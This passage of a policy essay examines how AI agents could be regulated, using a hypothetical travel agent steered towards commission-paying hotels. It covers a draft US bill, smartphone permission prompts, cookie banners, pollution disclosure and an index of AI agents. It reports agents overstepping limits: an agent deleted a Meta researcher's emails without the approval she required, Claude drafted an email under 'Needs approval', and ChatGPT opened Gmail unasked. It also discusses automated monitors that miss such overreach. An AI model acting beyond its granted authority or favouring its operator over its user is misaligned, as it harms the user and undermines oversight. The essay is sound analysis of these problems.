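| Registration | The agent's provider registers with the FTC before the agent uses a platform's interface | No, the platform can refuse unregistered agents |

The consent rule applies when an agent passes authority to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity". This wording is ambiguous. If "operated by another entity" applies to the whole phrase, the travel company needs Ruth's consent only for another company's subagents. If it applies only to "artificial intelligence system", the company may also need her consent for its own booking subagent. The summary of the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*,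 does not limit the rule to other companies.

The narrower reading would spare Ruth many requests about the company's internal arrangements, which can become wearying, and focus her attention on the hand-offs most likely to matter. But neither reading clearly covers model routing. No authority passes to another company if the travel company replaces one of its own models with another. If it rents the replacement, however, Ruth's authority arguably passes to a system the supplier operates, so the company might need her consent for each new supplier.

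Consent must also be specific, which is difficult when the agent picks its helpers during the task. The travel company could interrupt Ruth each time, or ask her at the start to approve any booking agent it might need. The second option is easier for her, but her consent might not count as specific.

The draft's second condition is that any outside agent that receives Ruth's authority must owe her the same duties as her own agent does. This protects her even if she approves without reading. A hotel chain's agent would then have to be loyal to Ruth while working for a company that wants her to pay more. The chain might refuse these terms. Ruth's agent could then still send the chain's agent a request but could not let it choose or pay on her behalf.

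The records would be useful mainly after something had gone wrong. They must cover "actions taken on the user's behalf", which would include the payment and probably the search. The draft does not expressly require them to include the agent's reasons, the names of its models or the options it rejected. Ruth might therefore get a complete record of her booking that didn't mention the €142 hotel. Goodman expects more, describing the records as reliable accounts of what an agent did and why.

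Registration would not require Ruth to check anything either, but it might involve little scrutiny at first. The FTC could let companies register by vouching for themselves, and it or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate them. A certified company would be presumed to comply, though others could challenge that with evidence. The draft bars any certifier that gets most of its revenue from one agent provider or large platform, but a certifier could still earn all its income from the industry.

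The draft bill may not cover agents that avoid the new interface. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not address an agent that controls a user's browser and deals with a platform as if it were the user. Ruth's agent fills in the hotel's form this way. The bill also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops US technical standards, to work on credentials that would let a platform verify an agent and the limits of its authority. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that nothing requires companies to use these credentials, and suggest making their use a condition of registration.

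### A duty of loyalty

The duty of loyalty would do most to address Ruth's overpayment. The draft bars an agent from benefiting itself to the user's detriment, causing them reasonably foreseeable harm, or going against their directions or reasonable expectations. The partner hotel met Ruth's stated requirements, so the agent arguably followed her directions. But she could reasonably expect it not to pass over a cheaper, better-rated and equally quiet hotel because of a commission.

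No notice or consent could release the company from this duty. Terms of service that conflict with it would not count in deciding what a user could reasonably expect. The travel company could not defend itself by showing that it had disclosed its commissions on page nine, or that Ruth had pressed the confirm button after reading a notice. Willis, who objects to disclosure as a fig leaf, favours this kind of rule.

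The draft does not ban commissions outright. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner, a company might still use affiliate links, which earn it money when a user buys, as long as it does not put its own interests ahead of the user's. The travel company could rewrite its instruction to favour a partner only when the partner's price and rating are at least as good as any other suitable hotel's. Ruth would then get the €142 hotel without reading anything. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push companies towards subscriptions and flat fees, which customers can at least compare.

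Genasci Smith and colleagues also argue for a duty of loyalty. They accept that disclosing conflicts of interest has value, but point out that a user may never see the options her agent rejected and may have let it act without asking her first. They would therefore regulate the agent's conduct. They compare the duty to a lawyer's obligation to put a client's interests first. They argue that legislators must create the duty because existing law probably would not impose it on companies that supply AI agents.

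Under their version, companies would have to disclose referral fees and similar arrangements, and could not steer people towards partners in ways that materially harm users' interests. They would also need users' informed consent to use data for other purposes, and users' approval before certain high-stakes actions. The experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that the disclosure requirement would be the weakest part, since advisers sometimes gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict.

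Genasci Smith and colleagues want to start with fields that already have such duties, like healthcare and finance, so their own example of an agent that books an overpriced partner hotel might not be covered at first. Warner's bill would cover shopping and travel from the start, but its duties formally apply to the agent, which is software. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that a duty on software would be unenforceable because software is not a legal person and has no assets. They would put the duty on the companies instead.

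The draft partly deals with this by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to ensure that their agents comply, and by holding them responsible for "a pattern or practice" of violations. But it prohibits conduct that benefits the agent, while the commission on Ruth's hotel goes to the company. A court would probably reject that defense from the travel company, but Congress could remove the doubt by naming the company in the clause.

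### Proof, auditing and enforcement

Goodman doubts that anyone can yet verify an agent's loyalty. People care about price, quality, status and ethics, often all at once, and an agent may have to guess how much each matters. A wrong guess may be hard to distinguish from favouritism. The travel company could say that its agent chose the €168 hotel because Ruth dislikes noise and that hotel seemed quieter, and nobody could disprove this from one booking.

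A large number of bookings would provide better evidence, because honest mistakes should not consistently favour hotels that pay commissions. Suppose an investigator runs 400 test requests without the line about partner hotels, and the agent chooses a partner 30% of the time, or in 120 cases. With the line restored, it chooses a partner in 200. If the line made no difference and the true rate was 30%, chance would typically move the total by about

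√(400 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 9 bookings.

A difference of 80 would be extremely unlikely. The investigator would not need to understand the agent's reasoning, but would need the company's cooperation to remove the line. The comparison would also miss any preference that the company had trained into the model.

Goodman's objection about auditing is stronger for systems of several agents. She points out that reliable explanations of an agent's reasoning do not yet exist, and that investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to the agent responsible. The lack of explanations is less serious for a rule about results, because ordinary software can record searches and payments even if nobody can explain why an agent chose one hotel over another. Tracing the responsible agent matters less if the law holds one company responsible for the whole task, as the draft could do for a company's own subagents.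 It remains a problem when several companies' agents share the work and each company blames another.

Goodman does not consider these gaps fatal, because a law can push an industry to develop the methods it needs. But that requires a capable regulator. Only the FTC would enforce the draft's duties, and Goodman warns that it has become less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners. Private lawsuits would not make up for a weak FTC. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect them to achieve little by themselves, because the harm is usually invisible and small for each user. Ruth, for example, is unlikely to sue over €78, even if she discovers it.

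The draft does have one feature that suits small, widespread harms. In setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. Suppose the travel company earns a 15% commission on Ruth's €504 booking, or €75.60, and would earn nothing from the independent hotel. If it expects to be caught and fined for one such booking in 100, the fine must exceed

€75.60 ÷ 0.01 = €7,560

per booking to make the preference unprofitable. If it expects to be caught for one in 1,000, the fine must exceed €75,600. Better audits would let the FTC deter the practice with much smaller fines.

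A loyal agent can still cause harm by mistake. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe an AI security researcher at Meta whose agent deleted emails after she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. The agent had nothing to gain from deleting them. The draft bill also requires agents to act with reasonable care, which might cover such a case, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not determine who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The bill would set up a working group on agents' mistakes, but only those that harm businesses or the government. If Ruth's agent booked the wrong month and the hotel refused a refund, the bill would leave open whether she or the travel company had to pay.

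## Listing tools and asking permission to use them

An agent's tools limit the damage it can do, regardless of its system prompt or model. For example, it can book a hotel for the wrong month only if it has a way to pay. A company can list these tools when the user installs the agent, or have the agent ask permission before using one. Smartphones have used both methods for apps.

### Android's permission lists

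Early Android phones showed an app's permissions, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, on a screen just before installation. The user could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones.

About 17% of people in each group looked at the permissions. That is 100 times the highest rate at which software shoppers opened a licence agreement, probably because everyone installing an app had to pass through the permissions screen. But ten of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could judge did not know that the screen listed permissions. Three others said they used to look but had stopped. Around 90% of apps requested at least one permission, so users could learn little about a particular app from seeing a warning.

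Few people understood the permissions they saw. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three of their questions about what a permission allowed. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card. In the interviews, Felt and colleagues asked participants whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. To conclude that the app couldn't, a participant had to know that Android had a separate permission for texting and notice that it was missing from the list.

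In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had once decided against an app because of its permissions. When the researchers asked people for details in person, only five of 25 could give any, and two of those five had understood the permissions very poorly. Only two people had paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and acted on them. But six had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles, so a few careful readers could warn others. This hardly happened with software licences.

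### Requests at the moment of use

Google had avoided asking people for permission while they were using an app because it feared they would approve every request without thinking. Felt and colleagues found that people dismissed the list of permissions at installation just as readily, and that the list didn't show how the app would use each one. The researchers advised Google to describe risks instead of technical resources and to drop warnings about harmless permissions. They opposed letting people refuse individual permissions until more people understood what the permissions meant.

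With Android 6.0 in 2015, Google began letting people refuse individual permissions. Apps have since had to ask for sensitive access, such as to the camera or location, when they first need it, and they get low-risk permissions automatically. Research published that year by Primal Wijesekera and colleagues supported the change. They recorded what apps did on 36 people's phones and later questioned the owners. At least 80% of the owners would have liked to block at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the requests, often because they had not expected the app to need the data.

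Bram Bonné and colleagues then followed 157 people using the new system for six weeks. Participants approved 84% of requests. They refused microphone access most often, about 23% of the time. They decided mainly by whether the app seemed to need the access. They were comfortable with 90% of their approvals, so they approved about 8% of all requests reluctantly (0.84 × 0.10). Asking in context helped people make choices they could explain, though the researchers could not check whether the apps deserved their trust.

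### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt has a one-sentence question and two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". If the user refuses, the phone withholds the identifier that advertisers had used to recognise the phone. Apple also bars developers from denying people a feature because they refused.

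Most people refused tracking. Flurry, an analytics company, estimated that about 12% of users worldwide accepted it in the first weeks, counting those who had switched off all such requests as refusals. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, later reported more than 40% acceptance among people who actually saw a prompt. By either estimate, refusal was far more common than with Android's permissions. Users lost nothing they could see by refusing tracking, whereas refusing camera access on Android could disable a feature they wanted.

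The refusals cost companies money. In February 2022, Meta estimated that Apple's change would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion, or roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. No privacy policy or label had such an effect, because neither gave users a button to cut off the data.

Some tracking continued after the change. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 apps before and after it and found about as much tracking code in both versions. A few apps instead recognised a phone by combining details of its settings. A company that designs a permission request for everyone may also have its own interests. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 over how it had imposed the system, partly because other companies' apps had to get consent more than once while Apple treated its own more leniently.

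### Cookie banners

European websites must also ask before most tracking, but each site designs its own banner, and many earn more when visitors accept. In a 2020 study, Midas Nouwens and colleagues tested different designs on 40 people. Moving the refusal button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The large effect of moving one button suggests that many answers depended more on the effort of refusing than on people's views about tracking.

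Christine Utz and colleagues ran larger experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping site. The position of the cookie notice, the number of choices and the highlighting of one button affected what people did. The researchers read EU law as requiring sites to leave every option off by default. They concluded that if sites did this, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to other companies' cookies.

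Repetition makes people less careful still. In a 2010 experiment with about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell varied the wording and buttons of a consent request. The more the request resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. They were less likely to accept when the wording was politer and stressed that they were free to refuse. People had apparently learned from years of licence agreements to accept such requests to get to what they wanted.

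In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that sites let people refuse cookies in one click, wait at least six months before repeating a request, and accept a choice that people set once in their browser. This would make cookie consent more like Apple's prompt. Companies that sell AI agents currently design their own permission requests, as websites do.

### How agents get access to tools

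For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. A user typically connects an account, such as her email, and then sets rules for it or answers requests as the agent works. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission.

These settings did not always do what their names suggested. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude once created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their instructions. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw an older session's access to a folder. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action its permission settings covered. Its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without asking.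 These products change quickly, but in these tests a user could not learn from an agent's settings page what the agent would do.

Permission requests can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, people had let the agent proceed without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the request was uninformative. For example, a request might show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script does. Android's permission requests had the same problem when they named resources instead of risks.

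Professionals also struggle with permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third admitted becoming less careful over time. But 98% were more willing to grant an agent access if it could only read, 62% would never let it see sensitive data, and 77% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported, and people tend to make their own behaviour sound better than it is.

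### What people approve

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's programming agent approved 93% of permission requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of requests if 97% are harmless. To measure attention, a researcher has to plant a request that people ought to refuse. Anthropic hired a research company to do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, a permission request showed them a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

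An automated check, in which a separate AI model reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that people approved, while people stopped only six that it let through. A company that used both would therefore have caught

937 + 6 = 943 commands,

or 89.6%. Asking the testers as well would have added about half a percentage point, in return for all the interruptions.

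Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. In Anthropic's March tests, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, which are much harder to catch than an obviously dangerous command. In the cases it missed, the check usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic warned then that the check was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. Willison agrees that the check is better than constant permission requests but notes that an 89% success rate means it fails in 11% of cases. He worries more about text that an attacker plants for the agent to read.

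People also turn off constant permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work. Some of these rejections are probably requests for improvement rather than signs of alarm. Still, people evidently engage more with a plan they can compare with what they wanted than with repeated requests to approve commands.

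### Supervising an agent for a day

Programmers are a poor guide to how Ruth would behave. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 Americans who did not work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar entries and an airport trip. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the person had asked and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The permission requests described each action in plain language, including any money involved.

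One group had to approve every action. For the second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and left the group to decide on the other ten, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
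|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The users' own rules protected them least. After adjustment, these rules blocked 20 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action did. They also blocked 14.5 points less than model screening did, though that gap was less certain. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. They approved the lounge pass in 19 of 31 cases, compared with 11 of 34 in the group that had to review every action.

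Part of that difference may arise because people who chose "never" got no requests, so only the others were asked. That cannot explain why the group blocked less overall. People who chose to be asked may have felt that this choice already protected them, but Yan did not test this. Participants reported feeling equally in control under all three designs, so a company could not detect the weaker protection from a satisfaction survey.

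Yan's participants still refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, even allowing for the different tasks. They saw at most 18 requests, in everyday language, and had just read what they were supposed to want. Some refusals may have come from personal taste more than vigilance, since a person can turn down a lounge pass because she dislikes lounges. But the comparison suggests that short sessions and plain wording help.

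### Four designs for Ruth's booking

Suppose Ruth's agent connects to four booking sites, her email account and a payment service. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 such connections, an average of 15 each, so a full list for Ruth's agent might have about 90 entries. Yan's collection leans towards tools for developers, which may come in larger sets. If the agent runs one search on each site and opens a page for each of the 41 suitable hotels, it takes 45 actions before proposing anything.

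| Design | What Ruth sees | Could it stop a wrong payment? | Could it reveal the €142 hotel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of tools | About 90 entries at installation | Only if she refuses the payment tool, and then the agent cannot book | No |
| Request before every action | At least 45 requests before the payment | Yes, if she is still reading | Only if she spots it among 41 hotel pages |
| Request before costly or irreversible actions | One request, before paying €504 | Yes, if she reads it | Only if the request shows alternatives |
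| Narrow access by default | A spending limit | Yes, above the limit | No |

The full list helps Ruth least. Almost every travel agent needs to search, send email and pay, so the lists would look much alike, as Android's did. A list is more useful when it contains something odd, such as access to her photographs, but an expert or reviewer is more likely than Ruth to notice that. Tool names can also mislead. When Yan had a language model sort tools by their names and descriptions, a rule blocking one category would have missed 14% of the tools that belonged in it.

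A request before every action buries the one that matters. A simple calculation shows which requests are worth making. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the chance that the user spots this, *L* the loss if she does not, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. A request is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 1% of actions are wrong and a request takes ten seconds of Ruth's time, which at €15 an hour costs about €0.04. If she catches 17% of errors, as testers did early in a session, a request before the €504 payment is worth

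0.01 × 0.17 × €504 ≈ €0.86,

about 20 times what it costs her. A request before a search is worth nothing, because a wrong search loses her nothing. On these assumptions, the agent should ask about any action that could cost her more than about €25. If earlier requests have worn her attention down to 5%, the threshold rises to about €83, and the agent would have to leave mid-sized mistakes unchecked. Each pointless request makes the useful ones less valuable.

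Narrow access protects Ruth even if she reads nothing. The company could give the agent a single-use card number with a limit of €540, which is three nights at her maximum of €180, and let it send email without reading her inbox. If the agent tried to book a €900 suite, the payment would fail. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 81% said they were more willing to grant access with a clear boundary. But narrow access has to be maintained, and Anthropic describes a closed environment for its coding agent as safe but laborious because someone has to configure each new ability. If a hotel required a deposit that took the total over €540, Ruth's booking would fail too, and she might remove the limit altogether.

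None of these limits would stop the agent from preferring partner hotels. The €168 room is within Ruth's budget, at a hotel the agent may book, through a tool it may use. An automated check would probably approve it too, because it fits her request. Permissions control what an agent can do, while the travel company's preference affects which of the permitted options it chooses. Ruth already had to approve the booking with a confirm button, and she pressed it because nothing on the screen gave her a reason not to.

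### Fewer requests, fewer chances to stop a mistake

Without permission requests, users cannot refuse an action before the agent takes it. The researcher at Meta whose agent deleted her emails had wanted it to wait for her approval, and a working request would have saved the emails. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also cites studies in which agents with a person involved outperformed fully autonomous ones, if the person could spot unwanted behaviour.

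That condition is hard to meet. In Yan's study, the group whose requests were screened by a model received eight fewer than the group asked to approve every action. The model still referred all seven unrequested actions to users, who blocked only slightly fewer of them than the other group did. Cutting requests is therefore fairly safe if the screening is good, but bad screening would remove the requests that users need. In Anthropic's production data, 2.4% of automatically checked sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of manually approved sessions. That comparison covers only sessions a safety system had already flagged, and users chose their own mode, so the automatic check may not explain the whole difference.

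Some people supervise agents as they work instead of approving their actions beforehand. An Anthropic study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns when they were new to it and in about 9% once they had experience. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they stepped in while an agent worked and 52% said they checked the result at the end. A programmer watching a screen can supervise an agent this way, but Ruth uses a travel agent so that she can do something else.

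Checking afterwards has its own weaknesses. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and made 28% fewer comments. Some of this could be justified trust, but the reviewers who came to approve more also tended to be those whose comments fell most, which suggests they were looking less closely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected what an agent had produced, but often did not obtain the evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding faults varied widely.

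Late checks work better when the user can undo the action. If the agent booked only rooms with free cancellation, it could pay first and then notify Ruth, who would have days to object. Yan similarly suggests that, for reversible actions, the agent announce what it will do and wait briefly for the user to cancel. This approach would not suit an email to the hotel or a look through Ruth's private messages, because she could not undo either one.

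When an agent asks for permission can matter more than how often it asks. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed that most agents ran a whole task before asking for confirmation, so one early error could ruin everything after it. They built a model that weighs the time a check takes against the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. In an experiment with 48 people, 81% preferred checks during the task to a single one at the end, and tasks with checks along the way took 13.5% less time.

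For Ruth, the natural place for such a check is after the subagent returns its six hotels and before the main model picks one. She would see the €142 hotel beside the €168 one and could choose between them in a few seconds. But the travel company would have to decide to put the check there, and it earns its commission only if she picks a partner hotel.

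## Disclosure to experts, regulators and software

Someone other than Ruth could check whether her agent passes over better hotels. An intermediary is a person, body or program that reads disclosures and gives users a judgement of them, as Simon Willison does when he compares versions of Claude's system prompt. Regulators and courts can also act on a disclosure without the user hearing about it. The American system for disclosing toxic pollution depends on such readers, because a factory's emissions rarely matter to the people who buy its products.

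### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed a law on chemical emergencies. According to Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, Congress added a little-noticed requirement at the last minute that manufacturers tell the public each year how much toxic material they released in ordinary operation, most of it legally. Neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor most environmental groups took much interest, because disclosure seemed weak compared with enforceable limits.

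The duty applied to factories with at least ten full-time employees that made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. Each factory reported its releases of each chemical on a standard form, and could estimate the amounts instead of measuring them. The EPA put the reports into a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI).

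According to Beierle's *Environmental Information Disclosure*, the first figures, which the EPA published in 1989, showed that 22,000 facilities had produced around six billion pounds of reportable substances. In 1985, Henry Waxman, a member of Congress, estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. Companies called his figure paranoid, but they later reported 2.7 billion pounds, more than 30 times as much. Graham and Miller say these totals added momentum to the stricter air pollution law that Congress passed in 1990.

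Company executives were among the most important readers. They had to add up the numbers and sign the reports, and many saw national totals for their own factories for the first time. Journalists and environmental groups used the data to make lists of top polluters, and executives who acted on the data wanted above all to keep their companies off the next list.

Ordinary residents needed more help, because the database is so large and complex that reading the raw data takes significant expertise, according to Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp in *Information Disclosure Policy*. Some state governments therefore published extracts or wrote their own analyses. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that cost about $450,000 to build. Visitors could enter a postcode, see which companies were polluting their county and with what, and send a prewritten message to a company's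 president. The data had been public for nine years, but almost as soon as Scorecard appeared, the head of the chemical manufacturers' association warned its members that they would have to cut releases further.

Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, mostly in the first five years. They have continued to decline. The EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis* reports a 54% fall over 25 years, during which the American economy grew by 75%.

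### Why the cause is disputed

Nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before 1987, so researchers cannot compare releases before and after the disclosure rule. They also disagree about how much of the fall in reported releases was real.

Some of it happened only on paper. Graham and Miller cite a study of reported waste between 1991 and 1994 which found that half of the reductions came from changes such as relabelling an activity as a kind of recovery that companies did not have to report. The reporting thresholds cause another distortion. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,000 pounds of it. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, it no longer has to report, and all 4,000 pounds disappear from the database although the factory still releases nearly as much. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimates that such gaps could account for up to 40% of the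 reported fall in Massachusetts. If the national figures were wrong by as much, the real fall would have been

46% × (1 − 0.40) ≈ 28%.

The reports are not always reliable. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared them with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the monitors did not always record the large drops that companies reported. Errors can also make companies look worse than they are. ProPublica reporters found what looked like a major scandal in the database, with dangerous emissions that no regulator had acted on, and then learned that none of it was true.

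Even where pollution fell, disclosure may not have been the main reason. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui (2005) studied oil refineries, which had reported some of the steepest reductions. Bui found strong evidence that these substantial reductions were a by-product of older rules on ordinary air pollutants such as sulphur and nitrogen oxides. Refineries that spent more on controlling those pollutants also released fewer toxic chemicals.

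Earlier researchers had emphasised pressure from investors, because heavy polluters' share prices fell when the EPA published new data. But the EPA published every company's data on the same day, so any other news that day could have moved all their shares together. Once Bui allowed for this, the effect on oil companies was no longer significant. Bui thinks disclosure most probably worked through state and local governments, which used the data to regulate more strictly. Refineries in states with their own targets for reducing toxic releases polluted less than those elsewhere.

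*Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment* (Bui and Helgeson, 2007), a later study of circuit board factories, is more favorable to disclosure. The factories' reported releases fell by 96% between 1988 and 2003. Bui and Helgeson attribute part of this to the closure of the dirtiest plants and part to existing pollution laws, but conclude that a significant fraction was probably due to TRI, directly or indirectly. Reductions were larger in states that had set targets, even though most of those states had no penalty for missing them. Bui and Helgeson infer that companies may have cut pollution voluntarily because they expected formal regulation if they did not.

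The way releases were measured also affected what companies did. TRI counted pounds regardless of toxicity, so a company could leave the list of top polluters by cutting a fairly mild chemical that it released in large amounts, or by switching to a chemical that was not on the government's list. Such substitution does not fully explain the overall decline, because releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16% between 1995 and 1999, more than twice as fast as total releases.

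For AI agents, the closest equivalent to pounds released would be a figure such as the average amount an agent's customers overpay. Based on the evidence from TRI, publishing that figure would affect the travel company most if a regulator was likely to act on a bad result.

### The AI Agent Index

No law requires a comparable database of AI agents, so a group of academics built one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The academics tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent, such as its price, model, tools, approval requirements and safety tests. They used only public information and corrections from the companies, and did not test how the agents behaved.

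They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, or 56%. Across all 1,350 entries they found nothing for 227, so the gap outside safety was much smaller:

(227 − 135) ÷ (1,350 − 240) ≈ 8%.

According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 23 of the 30 agents, there was no information about third-party testing. An empty entry means that outsiders cannot find any results, though the company may have run tests. Most of the agents run on another company's model, and the AI Agent Index warns that this leaves no single company clearly responsible for evaluating the whole system.

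It is hard to tell whether the index has changed what companies do. Staufer and colleagues gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry. Only 23% responded, and four of the 30 made substantive comments. That suggests most companies did not feel much pressure, though a company could ignore the email and still improve its next safety report. Comparing the index with the first one, from 2024, would not settle this, because the researchers changed which agents they included and kept only nine fields unaltered.

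A better test would keep the fields the same from year to year and compare agents that just qualified for the index with similar ones that just missed it. It would also need evidence from outside the entries, because a developer can fill an empty field by publishing a document it already had, which helps researchers but does not make the agent safer.

The index also differs from TRI in ways that probably weaken it. Companies face no penalty for leaving an entry empty, and the entries are texts averaging 14 words, which do not produce a list of the worst offenders. Ruth's agent would not be in the index, which covers only general-purpose agents.

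### Three gaps in California's training data law

California's AB 2013 requires companies to publish information about their training data. Shen and colleagues use the law to illustrate three gaps in transparency policy. The specification gap is between what a law is meant to achieve and the information it requires. The enforcement gap is between what the law requires and what companies are made to do. The impact gap is between publishing information and changing companies' practices or the public's understanding.

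The bill became less specific as it moved through the legislature. Its supporters wanted Californians to be able to make informed purchases, and a labour federation wanted workers to know about the data behind AI systems that might assess them. Industry groups objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets. Legislators then limited the law to generative AI, replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", and allowed general ranges instead of exact numbers, so the disclosures answer only the broadest questions about the data.

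| What someone might ask | What AB 2013 gives them | What would answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| Does the training data include personal information? | A statement of whether it does | The same statement, if it is accurate |
| Did the company train its model on my book? | A statement of whether any of the data is protected by copyright | A way to check whether a particular text is in the data |
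| Does the data represent people like me? | A summary of the sources | A large random sample of the data, or all of it |

It is hard to check whether a model was trained on a particular text. Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models reproduced passages that were not in their training data, apparently by combining fragments of other texts. An author who gets a model to reproduce her paragraph has therefore not proved that the company copied it.

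AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. California's attorney general can probably sue under a general law on unfair competition, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, whereas breaching the EU's transparency rules can cost a company €15 million or more. Private individuals can sue only if the failure to disclose itself cost them money, and they cannot claim penalties. Publishing as little as possible may be the cheapest choice for a company, since admitting that it trained on copyrighted books may invite a much more expensive lawsuit from their authors.

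The first disclosures fit that prediction fairly well. OpenAI posted a short document that lists broad categories, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google published one brief statement for services ranging from Search to YouTube, though it acknowledged that its data might include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect anyone's data or lead to better practices. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it destroys trade secrets, compels speech and does not make clear how consumers would benefit. The last argument is close to Shen and colleagues' criticism.

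Clearer summaries might still have little impact, because most developers train on as much of the internet as they can, and a customer who objected would struggle to find a company that doesn't. Shen and colleagues recommend that legislators choose one clear goal, require a standard format, and put a properly funded agency in charge. They also recommend that disclosures be written for journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can explain them to everyone else.

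H.R. 8094, the House bill on large AI models, would go some way towards this. The law firm Alston & Bird explains that the FTC would write the detailed rules and enforce them, although the bill creates no new penalties. It would apply to developers whose models have more than ten million monthly users, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or pose significant risks to security, civil rights or public health. Fully open-source models would be exempt. Besides an overview of the training data, these developers would have to publish:

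- the model's intended uses, known limitations and version history;
- how they monitor the model and respond to incidents;
- a summary of its test results, and the safeguards for high-risk uses such as healthcare and lending;
- the computing power used to train and run it.

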